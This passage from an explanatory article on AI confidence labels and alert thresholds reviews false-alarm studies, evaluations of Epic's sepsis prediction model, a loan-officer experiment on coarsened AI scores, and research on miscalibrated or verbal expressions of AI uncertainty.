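| False alarms only | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The last column measures how well the students told failures from normal trials, where 0 means guessing. Students with the false-alarm aid did worse than students with no aid at all. They still confirmed 93% of the real alarms, so they weren't ignoring the alarms, but they took four times as long as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge. Even so, they wrongly confirmed 35% of the false alarms.

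Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid. But they had to watch the gauge when the aid was silent, and their joystick control suffered. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge when it was silent. They watched the gauge anyway, and their joystick control was also worse than with the perfect aid. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

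Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. This difference could be even larger for trust labels. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a user who relies on a "trusted" answer may never find out that it was wrong. A user who checks a flagged answer and finds nothing wrong notices the false alarm at once. False alarms could therefore reduce users' trust in a system even when its confident errors do not.

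The groups were small and the error rates extreme, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other settings. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in 497 real-world warnings that aircraft might come too close together, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them.

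Alerts were correct 53% of the time for the controllers and 56% of the time (40 of 72 alarms) for the students with the false-alarm aid, so the share of correct alerts alone doesn't determine how people respond. The controllers often acted before the alert came, which suggests that they were following the traffic themselves and using the alert as a backup.

Driving research is also mixed. The results of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) fit the idea that many false alarms reduce compliance, but participants ignored the warnings in both the more and less reliable conditions. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false alarm rates. To know how users will respond to a label, a developer has to observe them using it.

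### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop it. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The score measures risk rather than uncertainty, but the same rates apply, with sepsis cases counted instead of errors.

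In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the health system used a threshold within Epic's suggested range. At that threshold, a score of 6, the model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations.

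| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis. Overall, 6.6% of patients developed sepsis, compared with 12.1% of those with an alert and 5.4% of those without one. The model therefore gave clinicians little reason to act on an alert and even less reason to be reassured by the absence of one.

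The number of checks needed to find one sepsis case depends on how researchers count. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, put it at eight patients, which matches the 12% precision. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 15 patients for a rule that alerts only once, when a patient's score first passes 6. If clinicians re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis within the next four hours.

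Many of the patients the model caught were already getting treatment. It identified 183 sepsis patients who did not receive antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed did receive timely antibiotics, which leaves about 684 whom the model missed and clinicians did not treat in time. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert (183 of 867), and it generated alerts in 38 hospitalisations for each one.

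### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the choice of threshold. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic said each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

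Epic is right that different users need different thresholds. A team whose job is to examine possible emergencies can handle more false alarms than a nurse in the middle of other work. But a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. Changing the threshold also can't improve how well the score ranks patients, and its AUROC in Michigan was only 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

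Part of that gap came from how each group defined sepsis. Singh explained that Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that billing codes define sepsis too imprecisely to be useful to hospitals or patients.

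The timing of an alert matters because a score can rise when a clinician orders tests or treatment for suspected sepsis. The score can then look accurate in an evaluation without giving the clinician any new information. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later study of data from 2019 and 2020, which concluded that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised and acted on it. Epic replied that the alerts were late because the researchers used a threshold several points higher than most customers did.

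Both replies can be true, since a low threshold produces more false alarms and a high one produces later alerts. But a hospital has to pick one threshold for each group of users, and both the number of false alarms and the delay in alerts have to be acceptable at that threshold.

Other tests of the first version also had mixed or weak results. In an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its average AUROC was 0.65 in a meta-analysis covered by TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic responded that the studies mostly covered first-generation models.

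### The newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems that had each tuned it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at each one that gave a detection rate of 60%.

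| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% detection | False alarm rate | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. At the same 60% detection rate, between 7% and 14% of the old version's alerts were correct. But the threshold needed to reach that rate ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or receive far more alerts.

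At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% in the 2021 test, with the same false alarm rate. But sepsis was less common in the newer data, so the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 12% to 13%, and clinicians saw little of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The 60% detection rate excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. The researchers left them out because the model isn't reliable that early without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the detection rate there to 42%.

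Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. The researchers' definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and a body fluid culture, which an alert may prompt a clinician to place. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed similar after hospitals adopted the new version, which makes a large effect less likely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same scores from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, the share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. For the definition used to train the model, the threshold that best balanced detection and false alarms was 9. It flagged 82% of encounters with sepsis and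 19% of those without it, and 11% of alerts were correct.

Whether results are counted per patient or per prediction can matter even more than the definition. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for initial evaluation.

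| Unit of counting | AUROC | Alerts that were right | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospitalisation | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Each prediction, looking eight hours ahead | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

A patient who never develops sepsis may trigger several false alerts but counts only once in the first row. The second row is closer to what a clinician experiences if the system repeats its alerts. Wong and colleagues found a similar burden, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

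Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the total, though most alerts were still false. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the same mute lowered the AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this happened because early false alerts often came from patients who later developed sepsis, so the mute silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

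These accuracy studies can't show whether the alerts save lives. Epic has cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which found that use of its system was associated with 4% lower sepsis mortality. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that measures them.

### Two labels against a probability

A hospital could show clinicians the score itself instead of an alert. A score contains more information than a label, but people may use it less well. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. They reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that was repaid or refusing one that wasn't.

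One group worked without AI, and a second saw an AI model's score as a probability. The other three groups saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group. Participants with the 50% threshold were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the probability and by 6 over those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability.

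The label can help by hiding distinctions that people misjudge. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying. Correct approvals and correct refusals earn the same bonus, so the best decision is to approve. A specialist who distrusts the model might refuse anyone below 65%. If the specialist sees only the label "above 50%", which also covers applicants at 70% or 90%, they are more likely to approve everyone with that label.

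The cuts at 30% and 70% were included to test whether any simple label would work. They did worse than the cut at 50%, which supports the theory that the cut should be where the best decision changes. The best decision changed at 50% only because both kinds of correct decision paid the same. If a lender lost four times as much on a bad loan as it earned on a good one, it should approve only applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

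The experiment favoured the label in one important respect, because the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked. Adding their judgement to the model's score did not help predict repayment, so the best they could do was follow the model.

Suppose a specialist learns of a job loss that isn't in the model's data and that lowers an applicant's chance of repaying by 30 percentage points. An applicant at 90% falls to 60% and should still get the loan, while one at 55% falls to 25% and should not. Both have the label "above 50%", so the specialist can't tell from the label which of them should get the loan.

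The benefit of AI assistance also varied between people. Men gained nearly four times as much as women, although both did about equally well without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each specialist's threshold from their past decisions would change it for about 45% of them and raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. When participants could choose what to see, more than half chose a two-way label or no AI over the full probability.

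### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Simple labels are only as useful as the scores behind them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for exactly half the puzzles.

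The label was well calibrated in eight cases, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. It was badly calibrated in seven, with the reverse pattern, and showed medium confidence in five. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was well calibrated and by 2 points when it was badly calibrated.

People tended to follow high-confidence advice even when it was wrong and to reject low-confidence advice even when it was correct. The second tendency had an odds ratio of 0.54 with well-calibrated labels and 6.29 with badly calibrated ones, where a value above 1 means people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it.

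The contrast was stronger than most real systems would produce, because the "well-calibrated" labels were always right and the "badly calibrated" ones were always wrong. A real "high confidence" band contains both correct and incorrect answers, so the 20-point gain better reflects what people can do with nearly perfect labels than what they would gain from typical ones.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested milder errors in displayed confidence, using percentages instead of labels. Participants tried to identify cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

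| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in the numerical confidence score, in either direction, removed at least a third of the benefit. Only 29% of participants noticed when the score was too low, and 26% when it was too high.

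In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three quarters then recognised the problem. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Uncertainty in words

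The wording of a language model's answer can also signal doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and all could consult other sources. For two groups, half of the AI's answers included a phrase expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

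People who saw the first-person wording agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no expression of doubt. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubts did not identify the wrong answers. The AI was right on only half the questions, so anything that made people rely on it less could improve their results. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same random doubts could have led people to reject good answers. The experiment shows that wording changes behaviour, but a developer still has to attach the doubtful wording to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

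### What a label leaves out

The case for a label is strongest when every user faces the same decision, with the same consequences, and has no relevant information that the system lacks. The developer can then set the threshold at the score where the best decision changes, and users save time because they don't have to interpret a number. The loan experiment met these conditions almost exactly. Sepsis alerts don't, because a false alarm has different consequences for a rapid response team than for a ward nurse, and a clinician at the bedside may know something that isn't in the record.

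Users who face different consequences from errors can't adjust a label they receive from someone else. In the 1,000-answer example, a cautious reader might want to check the accepted answers nearest the threshold, which include most of the missed errors. But all 780 accepted answers have the same "trusted" label, so the reader can't tell which are nearest the threshold.

A raw score may not help that reader either. Dutta and colleagues warn that an Epic score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A practical compromise is to show the label first and let users open its measured error rate, such as "trusted: 60 of 780 checked answers were wrong", along with the rate for answers that scored close to the one they are reading.
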